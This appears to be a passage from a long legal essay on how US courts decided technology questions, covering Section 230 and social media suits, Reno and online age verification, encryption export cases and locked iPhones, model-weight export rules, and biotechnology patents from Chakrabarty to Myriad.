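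In *Ninth Circuit Does More Damage to Section 230*, the law professor Goldman treats this record as strong support for the broad reading. He criticizes a judge who doubts that reading for disregarding dozens of precedents, hundreds of articles by specialists and the words of the statute's drafters. The precedents are stronger evidence for the broad reading if more of the judges reached it independently.

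California's Supreme Court discussed the main criticisms of *Zeran* at length in 2006 before adopting it. But the court worried that plaintiffs would bring their cases to California if its courts alone allowed such suits, and it admitted that the result was troubling. New York's highest court wrote in 2011 that it was following "what may fairly be called the national consensus". Uniformity is a respectable reason to agree with other courts, but a ruling made for that reason adds little evidence about what Congress meant.

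The broad reading also led courts to dismiss cases before plaintiffs could see the companies' records. Later courts therefore had few new facts about how services handled complaints, though such facts might have led someone to revise the reading.

In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, Rohingya refugees from Myanmar sued Meta for at least $150 billion, alleging that Facebook's algorithm had promoted posts inciting violence against them. On 28 April 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges unanimously held that Section 230 barred the claims, because their circuit treats recommending a post as publishing it. But all three also wrote or joined separate opinions arguing that their circuit reads the statute too broadly. "We have already tied ourselves to the mast," wrote Judge Ryan Nelson. The unanimous vote therefore overstates the judges' support for the broad reading.

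The three judges disagree about where their circuit went wrong. Nelson wants to restore the old distinction between publishers and distributors, which would undo *Zeran*. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, accepts that a decision to keep or remove a post is publishing. She traces at least part of the error to later cases, especially one from 2019, that extended the protection to recommending content and matching users with each other.

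Nelson also doubts that Facebook is a "product" under California law and thinks the refugees would probably have lost on that ground anyway. State courts might have decided years ago whether software is a product if Section 230 had not ended so many suits before the courts reached that question.

The refugees asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*, Meta opposed the request. Nelson himself thought a better case would come along, because Facebook's 2009 algorithm was primitive and did not tailor posts to each user. Berzon answered that the complaint did allege personal recommendations, and that it shouldn't matter whether Facebook tailored posts.

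### The Supreme Court declines, and a circuit splits off

The Supreme Court did not agree to interpret Section 230 until the statute was 26 years old, in *Gonzalez v. Google*. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student whom Islamic State gunmen killed in Paris in 2015, had sued Google under a federal anti-terrorism law, arguing that YouTube had recommended the group's videos. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred most of their claims. The justices heard the case in February 2023. The next day they heard *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a similar suit over a shooting at an Istanbul nightclub, but that case did not depend on Section 230.

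The Supreme Court decided both cases on 18 May 2023. In *Taamneh*, it held unanimously that the platforms had not knowingly given substantial help to the attack, so the plaintiffs had no claim under the anti-terrorism law. In *Gonzalez*, it said in a three-page unsigned opinion that the family's complaint seemed to fail for the same reason, and sent the case back to the lower court without interpreting Section 230.

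The justices had plenty of lower-court opinions and briefs. At argument, Justice Elena Kagan said they were not "the nine greatest experts on the Internet", but the opinion rests on the weakness of the claim, which was a sound reason to leave the larger question alone. A court can wait 25 years for other judges' views and then find that the case it picked doesn't require an answer. Meanwhile, the Ninth Circuit's other precedents stayed in force, and its panels kept extending them.

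The change in Section 230 law began with a free speech case. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform makes its own expressive choices when it selects and arranges other people's posts. Eight weeks later, the Third Circuit applied that idea to Section 230 in *Anderson v. TikTok*. TikTok had recommended videos of a "Blackout Challenge" to a ten-year-old girl, who died trying it. The court reasoned that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech, not information that someone else had provided, so Section 230 did not bar her mother's suit.

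Berzon thinks *Anderson* was right and that the two circuits now conflict. Nelson is sympathetic but more cautious, noting that speech can be a company's own under the Constitution but not under the statute, and that the Supreme Court has not connected the two. In *Moody*, the Court also left open whether an algorithm that only maximizes the time people spend on an app is expressive.

### The social media trials

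Plaintiffs had meanwhile found a way around the broad reading by suing over features that the companies themselves had designed. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and had allegedly encouraged teenagers to drive too fast. The danger did not depend on anything another user had posted. Thousands of plaintiffs then brought similar claims over features such as endless scrolling, which they say addict young users.

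*'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports jury verdicts in two of these suits, against Meta in New Mexico on 24 March 2026 and against Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles the next day. The New Mexico jury awarded $375 million, and on 7 August a judge ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million into a youth mental health fund, according to *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Los Angeles jury awarded a young woman $6 million.

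Meta asked the Los Angeles judge to throw out that verdict under Section 230, arguing that the woman was addicted to other people's content rather than to its platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The judge refused in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies appealed in July, according to Talk 650 KSTE's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). California's appeals courts may now decide how Section 230 applies to addictive design with a full trial record, which the judges in *Zeran* never had. Their reading of the federal statute would not bind federal courts.

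The federal suits are consolidated in a multidistrict proceeding before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland. She held that Section 230 barred some of the claims but not others. She doubted the theory that the companies should have warned users about their products, but let it proceed "for now" because the case was young and the law unsettled. Meta and TikTok appealed immediately, before trial. They argued that Section 230 gives them immunity from suit, a right not to face trial that a later appeal could not restore.

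On 10 August, Nguyen and two other judges dismissed the appeals. A party can appeal before the end of a case only if the order finally settles a question, the question is separate from the merits, and a later appeal would come too late to protect the right at stake. The judges held that the appeals met none of these conditions. Section 230 gives a company a defence to liability, and an appeals court can still uphold that defence after a judgment. Congress has expressly granted immunity from suit in other statutes but did not do so in this one. Earlier Ninth Circuit opinions had sometimes used the phrase "immunity from suit", but Nguyen explained that none had considered what followed from it. Only the Tenth Circuit had addressed the question directly, and it reached the same answer in 2016.

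EPIC, a privacy group, explains that courts usually allow only one appeal per case so that parties can't prolong a suit by appealing each ruling separately. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) objects that Section 230's whole value was quick dismissal, because a site that fears years of litigation will delete lawful posts. Cope (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes a similar objection in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* and stresses that the ruling affects small services as well as large ones.

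These critics have identified a real drawback, but the ruling leaves the motion to dismiss intact. The Ninth Circuit has since upheld the dismissal of a Canadian news site's suit over its cancelled Facebook account, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban*. Companies lose the chance to appeal before trial when a judge rules against them. Because plaintiffs can still appeal a complete dismissal at once, appeals judges will tend to see cases that ended early without evidence and cases that a company fought all the way to a judgment.

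Few companies may want to go that far. The first federal trial, over claims by state governments, opened in Oakland on 18 August. On 26 August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle with 47 states, according to WPLG's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026) takes its slightly lower figure from court records. Meta will also limit teenagers' time on its platforms and the "likes" they see, according to *Meta to pay $17 billion* (Lecher, 2026). The largest of the cases thus ended without a judgment, 16 days after the appeals court told Meta to come back once there was one.

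Stanciuc counts about 2,400 remaining suits in the federal proceeding, and Techdirt counts more than 3,000. The first school district trials are due in February 2027. In late October, Meta and Snap went to trial in a case that Deccan Chronicle's *Meta, Snap Face Major US Legal Test of Youth Social Media Addiction* (2026) describes as only the second with individual plaintiffs. Settlements have already changed how teenagers use Instagram, but the main legal question about Section 230 is still open.

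### *Reno* and the facts of 1996

The House wanted to encourage online services to moderate content themselves, while the Senate wanted criminal penalties, and the same law included both approaches. Alongside Section 230, the Communications Decency Act made it a crime to send "indecent" material to anyone under 18, or to display "patently offensive" material online where a minor could see it. The American Civil Liberties Union sued on the day President Clinton signed the law.

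To get a quick answer, Congress had the act send constitutional challenges to a special court of three judges, with a direct appeal to the Supreme Court. In the spring of 1996, the three judges heard witnesses and watched demonstrations of the internet in their courtroom. The parties agreed on 356 of the 410 findings of fact, so the judges had to resolve only 54 from the evidence. The Supreme Court ruled on 26 June 1997, less than 17 months after the act became law. The case shows that courts can rule quickly and still be well informed if someone plans for the evidence.

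Justice John Paul Stevens used these findings to explain why the internet differed from radio and television, which the government may regulate more heavily. The internet had no shortage of channels, and users seldom came across sexual material by accident. He also relied on the findings to assess age checks. A person posting to a newsgroup or chat room had no effective way to learn readers' ages. Commercial sites could ask for a credit card, but the cost would have shut down many that charged nothing. The act would therefore have kept adults from much speech they had a right to see.

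Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed with most of the result but was more cautious about how long it would last. She compared age limits to zoning, which keeps children out of adult shops but lets adults in. She judged the act by the internet of 1997, when online zoning was not practical, but she expected the technology to improve.

Lessig (1998), in *What Things Regulate Speech*, argued that *Reno* had sent the law in a direction "we will later regret". The challengers had persuaded the Court that private filtering software would protect children with less damage to speech. Lessig thought filters were worse because they blocked far more than any valid law could. In *Constitutional Law and the Law of Cyberspace*, he added that companies kept their lists of blocked sites secret, so nobody could check them. He observed that a shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child, but a website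 can't. He proposed that sites put a hidden tag on material harmful to minors, which a browser could detect if parents had switched on that setting, so adults would not have to identify themselves.

Congress instead passed the Child Online Protection Act in 1998, a narrower criminal law that covered commercial sites and gave them a defense if they checked visitors' ages. Lessig predicted that it would fail because adults would still have to show identification. The Supreme Court ruled against the law 5–4 in 2004, but mainly because filters might work better. The justices sent the case back partly because the findings about technology were already five years old. The law never took effect, and the litigation ended only in 2009.

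### From *Reno* to *Paxton*

States later tried again to keep minors from seeing sexual material online. In 2023, Texas required websites to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The Fifth Circuit upheld the requirement under a very lenient test, despite the 2004 decision. The Supreme Court also upheld it, 6–3, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025), but applied a stricter, intermediate test, which asks whether a law serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

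Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, didn't overrule *Reno*. He treated the 1996 act as a ban that had reached adults as well as children, whereas the Texas law only required adults to prove their age. He also described how much had changed since the earlier cases, when many homes had no internet connection and no teenager had a smartphone. Kagan replied in dissent that the Court had applied its strictest test to similar laws four times, and that the Texas law might have survived that test anyway.

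*Reno*'s holding that online speech deserves full protection rested on features of the internet that have mostly lasted, and *Paxton* did not overturn it. *Reno*'s objection to age checks has held up less well, because it rested partly on what they cost and how well they worked in 1996. Justice O'Connor had treated that part as provisional. The majority could have done the same without weakening its main holding, and a legislature would then have known which facts it had to change.

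Congress can correct a statutory ruling more easily than a constitutional one, but that difference does not fully explain either history. Congress could have amended Section 230 at any time and made one major exception, for sex trafficking, in 2018. It could not override *Reno*, and its second attempt failed after a decade in court. Yet the Supreme Court revised the constitutional law on age checks in 2025 and has still not interpreted the main clause of Section 230.

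### Growth and lock-in

Many defenders of the 1997 rulings believe that early protection let online services grow. A start-up could let strangers post reviews, videos or encyclopedia entries without reading each one first, and investors did not have to guess what a jury might award. Most of the largest such services did begin in the United States. British experience also supports part of Wilkinson's forecast. In *Godfrey v. Demon Internet* (1999), an English judge faced much the same problem as the *Zeran* court and held that a provider lost its defence once it ignored a complaint. Three years later, England's Law Commission found that the rule pressured providers to remove material without considering whether it was true.

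But the timing does not fit well with the idea that the rulings caused the growth. According to the findings in *Reno*, about 40 million people used the internet in 1996 and 200 million were expected to by 1999, so growth was already very fast before either ruling. The United States also had more venture capital and a larger home market than other countries. And American services grew under a notice rule for copyright, which Section 230 does not cover. Since 1998, a service that hosts infringing files has generally had to remove them after a valid complaint to keep its protection from liability. YouTube became enormous under that rule. It is therefore doubtful that liability after notice would have destroyed such companies, though accusations of libel are harder to check than most copyright claims, and a small forum can't afford YouTube's staff.

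The opposing view is that one early appellate reading fixed a rule that judges then found very hard to reopen. The opinions in *Doe 1* are the best evidence for this view, since three judges applied a rule that none of them would have chosen. The 2026 verdicts suggest that some earlier plaintiffs might have won if a jury had heard their cases. Yet Congress had many chances to correct *Zeran*, and a House committee report endorsed it in 2002. The drafters, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, have also supported a broad reading, though lawmakers' later statements are weak evidence of what Congress enacted. *Lemmon* shows that judges could narrow the protection without overruling earlier decisions.

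Nobody knows how the American internet would have developed if *Zeran* had come out the other way. Services might have deleted more lawful posts, removed threats sooner, or both, and Congress might have stepped in within a year, as it did after *Prodigy*. European countries are an imperfect comparison because their residents mostly used services that American companies had built under American law. It is equally hard to trace the harms to the ruling. A duty to act on complaints about particular posts would have helped Zeran, but it might not have stopped a company from designing an endless feed. The two views are also compatible. If early protection helped services grow, it increased the number of people and businesses that relied on it, which made the rule harder to change.

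## Encryption, export controls and access to locked phones

*Reno* and *Zeran* shaped internet law for decades, but the encryption lawsuits of the same years ended without a final ruling. The plaintiffs still got most of what they wanted. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until late 1996, the US government classified strong encryption software as a munition, and anyone who wanted to publish it online generally needed a licence.

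### Code as a munition

Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that includes printed computer programs. Officials allowed the book but not a disk of programs from it. In June 1995 the department rejected his appeal, confirming that the disk was a "defense article" (State Department, 1995).

President Clinton moved control over nonmilitary encryption exports to the Commerce Department in December 1996, but exporters still needed licences. Under the new rules, as Judge Fletcher (1999) describes them in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, "export" included posting a program on a website that foreigners could reach. Printed code was exempt, though officials reserved the right to restrict pages that a reader could easily scan into a computer. Other software escaped control if it was publicly available or foreign suppliers already offered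 it, but encryption did not. Officials judged each application by whether the export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the President, who had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision.

### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

Karn's case produced the first ruling, in March 1996, and he lost. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Judge Richey (1996) called his constitutional claims "merit-less" and the dispute a "political question" for the elected branches. Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment covered the source code, but upheld the control because it was not aimed at the ideas in the code. Karn appealed, but the move to the Commerce Department changed the rules he was challenging, so the D.C. Circuit sent the case back to the trial court in *Karn v. U.S. Department of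 State* (1997), an unpublished order that lawyers may not cite as precedent.

Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit was more successful. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had written Snuffle, a program of less than four pages that turned a hash function, which reduces data to a short fingerprint, into a method of encryption. Export rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, and he wrote the program partly to show how easily anyone could build encryption from one. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the program and his academic paper about it. It dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued.

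Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, ruled for Daniel Bernstein three times. In April 1996 she held that source code is speech. That December she held that the State Department's licensing scheme was a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. In August 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's version. Her order against enforcement did not take effect while the government appealed.

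On 6 May 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel agreed with her by two to one. Fletcher's opinion depends on the difference between source code, which programmers write and read, and object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Cryptographers, she wrote, use source code "in much the same way that mathematicians use equations". Bernstein had filed expert statements to show this, and the government offered no evidence against them.

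The government argued that it was regulating what the code did, not what it expressed. Fletcher replied that code does not lose its protection as speech just because it also has a practical function. Computers would soon obey spoken commands, and by the government's reasoning officials could then require a license to talk. She struck down the rules because they gave officials unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and provided no review by a judge.

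Fletcher stressed that her holding was narrow. She held only that encryption source code, as cryptographers use it, is expressive, and she gave no opinion on object code. But she found the regulations too interwoven to separate the unlawful part from the rest, so she left in place Patel's broader declaration, which also covered related devices and technology.

Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, thought encryption code was more like conduct than speech, because most people download it to use it rather than read it. He would have let Bernstein argue only that the rules were unlawful as applied to his own academic work. That might have protected Bernstein while leaving the licensing scheme in place for everyone else. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher but saw merit in Nelson's view, and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

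On 30 September 1999, a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to rehear *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* before a larger bench. Chief Judge Hug withdrew the panel's opinion, but the rehearing never took place.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department cleared a printed chapter of his textbook but told him that an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained the programs. Judge James Gwin ruled against him in July 1998. Karn's lawyers at Venable (1998) told the judge in Karn's case that Gwin had expressly disagreed with Judge Patel.

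The Sixth Circuit reversed Gwin on 4 April 2000. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Martin (2000) compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that a court should consider the code's function later, when deciding whether the government has a good enough reason to regulate it. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce it. But the Commerce Department had amended its rules in January, after oral argument, so the court sent the case back without deciding whether the licensing scheme was lawful.

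| Ruling | What the court held about source code | What remained binding on other courts |
|---|---|---|
| *Karn*, trial court, 1996 | Assumed that it was protected, and upheld the control | Nothing |
| *Bernstein*, trial court, 1996–97 | It is speech, and the licensing scheme was a prior restraint | Nothing |
| *Junger*, trial court, 1998 | Too functional for protection, and upheld the control | Nothing; reversed on appeal |
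| *Bernstein*, Ninth Circuit panel, 1999 | Expressive as cryptographers use it, and the scheme was a prior restraint | Nothing; opinion withdrawn |
| *Junger*, Sixth Circuit, 2000 | Protected, but no decision on the scheme | The holding on protection, in federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee |

The rulings' reputation exceeds their legal authority. *Bernstein v. United States Department of States*, an article in MTSU's encyclopedia, still calls Patel's 1997 decision the leading case on encryption and free speech, though no other judge ever had to follow it.

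### Why the government changed the rules

The White House announced a new export policy on 16 September 1999, and the Commerce Department put it into effect on 14 January 2000. The policy let companies sell encryption of any strength to most private customers abroad after a single technical review. It also let anyone post freely available encryption source code online without a review, as long as they told the department where to find it.

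Some credit the lawsuits with changing the export rules. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represented Bernstein, says that his case "changed United States export regulations" (quoted in Rozenshtein 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). The announcement did come four months after Fletcher's ruling. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) predicted that the ruling would force the administration and Congress to rethink their approach if it survived, but called that a huge "if". The government had also won before two of the three trial judges, and the order against it was on hold.

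Software companies had been lobbying against the controls for years, and the government began to relax them before any appeals court had ruled. In late 1998 it allowed exports of products with fairly weak 56-bit keys and let banks have stronger ones. By 1999, more than 250 of the 435 members of the House were sponsoring a bill to remove most of the controls. Foreign competition strengthened the companies' case, because a foreign buyer refused an American product could often find another. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries that year.

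Commercial pressure probably explains most of the change, since it started earlier and would have continued if the government had won the rehearing. The lawsuits may better explain why the new rules let people publish source code so freely. Large software companies mainly wanted to sell finished products, while Bernstein and Junger had sued over publishing source code, where the government's legal position was weakest. But no one can say how much the courts contributed, because all the pressures favored looser rules.

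In the three suits, judges from different circuits had considered similar rules and reached different answers, which gave the Supreme Court some of what advocates of percolation want. The new policy made those answers largely useless because it removed most of the dispute before the justices could settle it. It also left open whether the government had the power to impose such rules. An agency that relaxes its own rule can tighten it again, while a Supreme Court ruling for Bernstein would have been much harder to reverse.

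### Two locked iPhones

By 2016 the government's problem was encryption on phones Americans already owned. In two cases, prosecutors had a warrant to search an iPhone but not its passcode, and asked a judge to order Apple to help unlock it. They relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions. The Supreme Court had used it in 1977 to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled.

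The California case concerned the phone of one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino in December 2015. On 16 February 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to write software that would stop the phone from erasing itself after ten wrong guesses and let the FBI try passcodes by computer. She issued the order before hearing from Apple, which then asked her to withdraw it. Apple argued, among other things, that code is speech and that the government could not force it to speak.

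In Brooklyn, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein asked for Apple's views before ruling on the government's request for help with a drug dealer's phone. The phone ran older software, so Apple could have extracted data without writing anything new, as it had in dozens of earlier cases. The government was therefore asking for less than it had in the San Bernardino case, but Orenstein refused its request on 29 February. He reasoned that Congress had considered imposing such duties on technology companies and had chosen not to, so a judge should not use a general law to impose them.

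Neither judge's decision bound any other court, and neither dispute reached an appeals court. The day before a hearing in California, the government said someone had shown it another way into the phone. A week later it reported success and dropped the case. In April it also dropped its challenge to Orenstein's ruling, because someone had supplied the passcode for the phone in that case. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2018 that the FBI had not asked all its own specialists and contractors for help before telling Pym it needed Apple's. Asking them all first would have been better for the investigation, but it might have meant that no court considered the question.

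Police now mostly get into locked phones with tools bought from companies such as Cellebrite. These tools exploit flaws in phone software. Apple fixes the flaws it learns of, and the companies look for more. Upturn, a research group, reported in 2020 that more than 2,000 American law enforcement agencies had bought such tools. Police can also use a warrant to get whatever Apple can read in a customer's online backups. In practice, Apple doesn't have to write software to defeat its own security, but the police may defeat it if they can. This arrangement helps small police forces with little money less than it helps the FBI, and it gives the government a reason to keep software flaws secret.

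In April 2016, Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein circulated a bill that would have made companies decrypt data when a court ordered it, but Congress never voted on it. Britain, by contrast, passed the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which lets a minister, with a judge's approval, order a company to maintain the ability to provide data. In February 2025, after reports of a secret order of this kind, Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new users in Britain. The Act settled who could give the order, but it left customers worse off and unable to see or challenge the order.

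### From source code to model weights

The encryption cases matter to AI because developers can publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. In comments to a US agency, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024) warned that the First Amendment may require the government to tailor its policy on models with published weights. The argument is that courts protected source code because specialists use it to share ideas, even though most people can't read it. AI researchers share and study weights, so requiring a licence to publish them would also be a prior restraint.

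Rozenshtein, a law professor, makes the strongest objection, that people do not read weights. A programmer can read a page of source code and see how it works. A typical model's weights are billions of numbers, and even an expert has to run the model or analyse it by computer to learn anything from them. Rozenshtein therefore regards weights as instructions to a machine. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, agree and classify sharing weights as conduct. Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. A ban might violate the rights of people who need the weights to use a model, and someone might publish weights as a protest against regulation.

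His objection answers *Bernstein* well, since Fletcher relied on evidence that cryptographers read and write source code. It is weaker against *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a Second Circuit case about a program that unlocked DVDs. Rozenshtein says courts have avoided protecting object code, but Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, reads *Corley* as presuming that the First Amendment covers even object code when one programmer uses it to communicate with another. That would not help a publisher of weights much, because the *Corley* court still upheld the ban on the program, reasoning that the law targeted what the program did. A court could likewise accept that weights are speech and still allow the government to restrict them.

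*Defense Distributed* concerns files for printing guns at home. Writing for the Third Circuit in February, Judge Krause held that the First Amendment covers code only when the particular use communicates ideas, and does not protect purely functional code. Under the ruling, judges should consider what kind of code it is, who is communicating with whom, and for what purpose. The company lost because its complaint did not explain what its files communicated, and it had turned down a chance to add the details. A publisher of model weights now knows what evidence to bring in that circuit, but not whether it would be enough. Defense Distributed (2026) argues in its petition to the Supreme Court that the ruling created a circuit split. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). The justices have not yet said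 whether they will hear the case.

No court has ruled on an export control for model weights, partly because the government has hardly tried one. The Commerce Department issued the first in January 2025 and withdrew it that May. The rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but *The Open Weight Paradox*, an article on an online forum, points out that it exempted models whose weights the developer had published.

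According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the US government told Anthropic in a letter of 12 June 2026 to deny foreign nationals the use of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company responded by shutting them off for everyone. The essay questions whether answering a user's prompt is an "export", because the user never sees the weights or the source code. It adds that the rule on disclosing technology to foreigners inside the United States covers source code but expressly excludes object code, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code. The government might answer that foreign developers can copy much of a model's ability by asking it enough questions.

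EFF argued that restricting AI models raises the same free speech concerns as restricting encryption. The comparison is strongest on official discretion, since Anthropic received the letter without warning. It is weakest on whether using a model counts as publishing. Legion LegalTech, an American company with Canadian developers, sued the US government on 23 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). A week later, the Commerce Department lifted the controls in return for security commitments from Anthropic (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

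Legion then dropped its suit. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer complained, in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), that every company building on American AI still faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". Legion had waited only a week for the government to relax its rules, compared with more than four years for Bernstein, so a judge did not have time to decide whether the department could send another such letter.

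## Biotechnology patents, human tissue and field trials

In biotechnology, unlike encryption, the Supreme Court gave lasting answers to two closely related questions, one early and one late. In 1980, when the industry consisted of a few young companies, the Court decided that an inventor could patent a living organism. It did not decide whether anyone could patent a human gene until 2013, after the Patent Office had been granting such patents for about thirty years.

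### A patent on a bacterium

In 1972 Ananda Chakrabarty, a microbiologist at General Electric, applied for a patent on a bacterium he had altered to break down oil spills. He had given it several plasmids (pieces of DNA separate from the chromosome), each of which let it digest a different component of crude oil. No natural bacterium could do this. The patent examiner allowed his claims to the method of making the bacteria but refused his claim to the bacteria themselves, partly because they were alive. The Patent Office's appeals board agreed that living things were not patentable, but a specialized appeals court reversed the board's decision.

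In *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), five U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled that Chakrabarty could patent his bacterium. The statute allows a patent on "any" new and useful "manufacture" or "composition of matter". Chief Justice Warren Burger gave these words their ordinary meaning and cited congressional reports from 1952, which said the law covered "anything under the sun that is made by man". Nobody could patent a newly discovered mineral or wild plant, but Chakrabarty's bacterium was markedly different from anything in nature. Burger distinguished products of nature from things people had made, whether or not they were alive.

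Justice William Brennan, writing for the four dissenters, pointed out that Congress had passed special laws in 1930 and 1970 to protect new plant varieties, and had expressly excluded bacteria from the second. He argued that Congress would hardly have needed those laws if general patent law already covered living things. Burger replied that the plant laws dealt with other problems, such as the difficulty of describing a new rose in writing. He added that Congress had used general words in the patent statute because nobody can foresee the most important inventions.

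Opponents of the patent had also warned that genetic research might spread disease and pollution. Burger wrote that the Court was "without competence" to weigh these dangers, and that doing so required the kind of investigation that legislatures can conduct. He doubted that refusing patents would reduce the risk much, since scientists had already done much research without knowing whether they could patent the results. Congress remained free to exclude engineered organisms from patent protection, as it had excluded inventions useful only in atomic weapons.

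This division of work was sensible. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, but it does not permit the owner to release a bacterium into a river. Denying the patent would have been a poor way to control the risk, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency, had already issued safety guidelines for the research it funded.

The Court would have learned little by waiting. One specialized court heard most appeals from the Patent Office, so there were no rulings from different circuits to compare, and that court had already considered the question twice. The question was also about what a statute meant, and more experience with engineered bacteria would have done little to answer it. Congress could amend the statute if the justices misread it.

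Burger and Brennan both called the question narrow, but the Patent Office relied on the Court's answer to accept patents on plants in 1985 and to grant one on a mouse in 1988. Congress let those patents stand, though in 2011 it barred patents on human organisms.

Many accounts also credit the ruling with helping the industry grow. Coyne (2021) writes that it allowed young companies to protect their living products and profit from the revolution in genetic engineering. Genentech, which had filed a brief supporting Chakrabarty, went public four months after the decision, and its share price more than doubled on the first day.

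The Chakrabarty ruling probably encouraged investment, but the timing isn't enough to tell by how much. Genentech was founded in 1976 and had produced human insulin in bacteria by 1978, without any assurance that it could patent an organism. In December 1980, Congress made it easier for universities to own patents on federally funded research, and Stanford received a patent on the basic method of splicing genes. Either event could also have encouraged investors. Brennan noted that nobody was contesting Chakrabarty's patents on his processes, so companies would have kept some protection if he had lost. A patent on the organism was worth more, though, because a competitor with a sample can grow it.

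### Gene patents before *Myriad*

The Court in *Chakrabarty* did not say whether a human gene was a product of nature. The Patent Office reasoned that a gene isolated from the rest of the chromosome was a new composition of matter, and began granting patents on that basis in the early 1980s. The office had created a de facto rule once before, when it refused a patent in 1889 on a fiber from pine needles. People came to treat that decision as a general bar on patenting plants, which lasted until Congress passed the 1930 law.

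*How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation*, by the economists Sampat and Williams (2015), explains that patent applicants have listed DNA sequences in a standard format since the 1990s, so researchers can extract the sequences by computer and match them to known human genes. Using this method, Kyle Jensen and Fiona Murray found in 2005 that US patents explicitly claimed sequences from about 20 percent of human genes. Sampat and Williams, whose data included later grants, found claims on 7,975 of 26,440 genes, or about 30 percent. Some patents covered only part of a gene or a particular use of it, so these figures do not mean that companies owned 30 percent of the genome.

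Companies had come to rely on DNA patents. *The emergence of commercial genomics*, a study of the industry from 1990 to 2004, counts 3,683 US patents based on DNA held by independent genomics firms. Ten firms held 64 percent of these patents, which made up between 44 and 93 percent of their portfolios.

This practice lasted so long partly because a refusal by the Patent Office reaches court more easily than a grant. Chakrabarty could appeal as soon as the office turned him down, just as Stephen Thaler could sue when the Copyright Office refused to register his AI-generated picture. An applicant who receives a patent has nothing to appeal. Outsiders could usually contest whether a gene was patentable only if the patent's owner sued or threatened them, and a threatened laboratory could avoid the expense of a lawsuit by giving up the work.

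Myriad Genetics had located two genes, BRCA1 and BRCA2, in which certain mutations greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. It applied for one of its BRCA1 patents in 1995 and received it in 1998. Myriad then told other laboratories to stop testing for the mutations, and most did.

In 2009, a group of medical associations, researchers and patients sued to have the patents declared invalid. The appeals court held that only one plaintiff, the geneticist Harry Ostrer, had standing. Myriad had threatened him, and he said he would start testing as soon as the patents were struck down. The challenge to a practice that affected thousands of genes therefore depended on one doctor's circumstances.

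According to Justia's *Assoc. for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics, Inc* (2013), the trial judge held the patents invalid, but the Federal Circuit, which hears almost all patent appeals, disagreed. It kept that view even after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of a new ruling on patents and laws of nature. The justices then took the case and ruled unanimously on 13 June 2013, less than two months after argument, according to SCOTUSblog's *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics, Inc* (2013).

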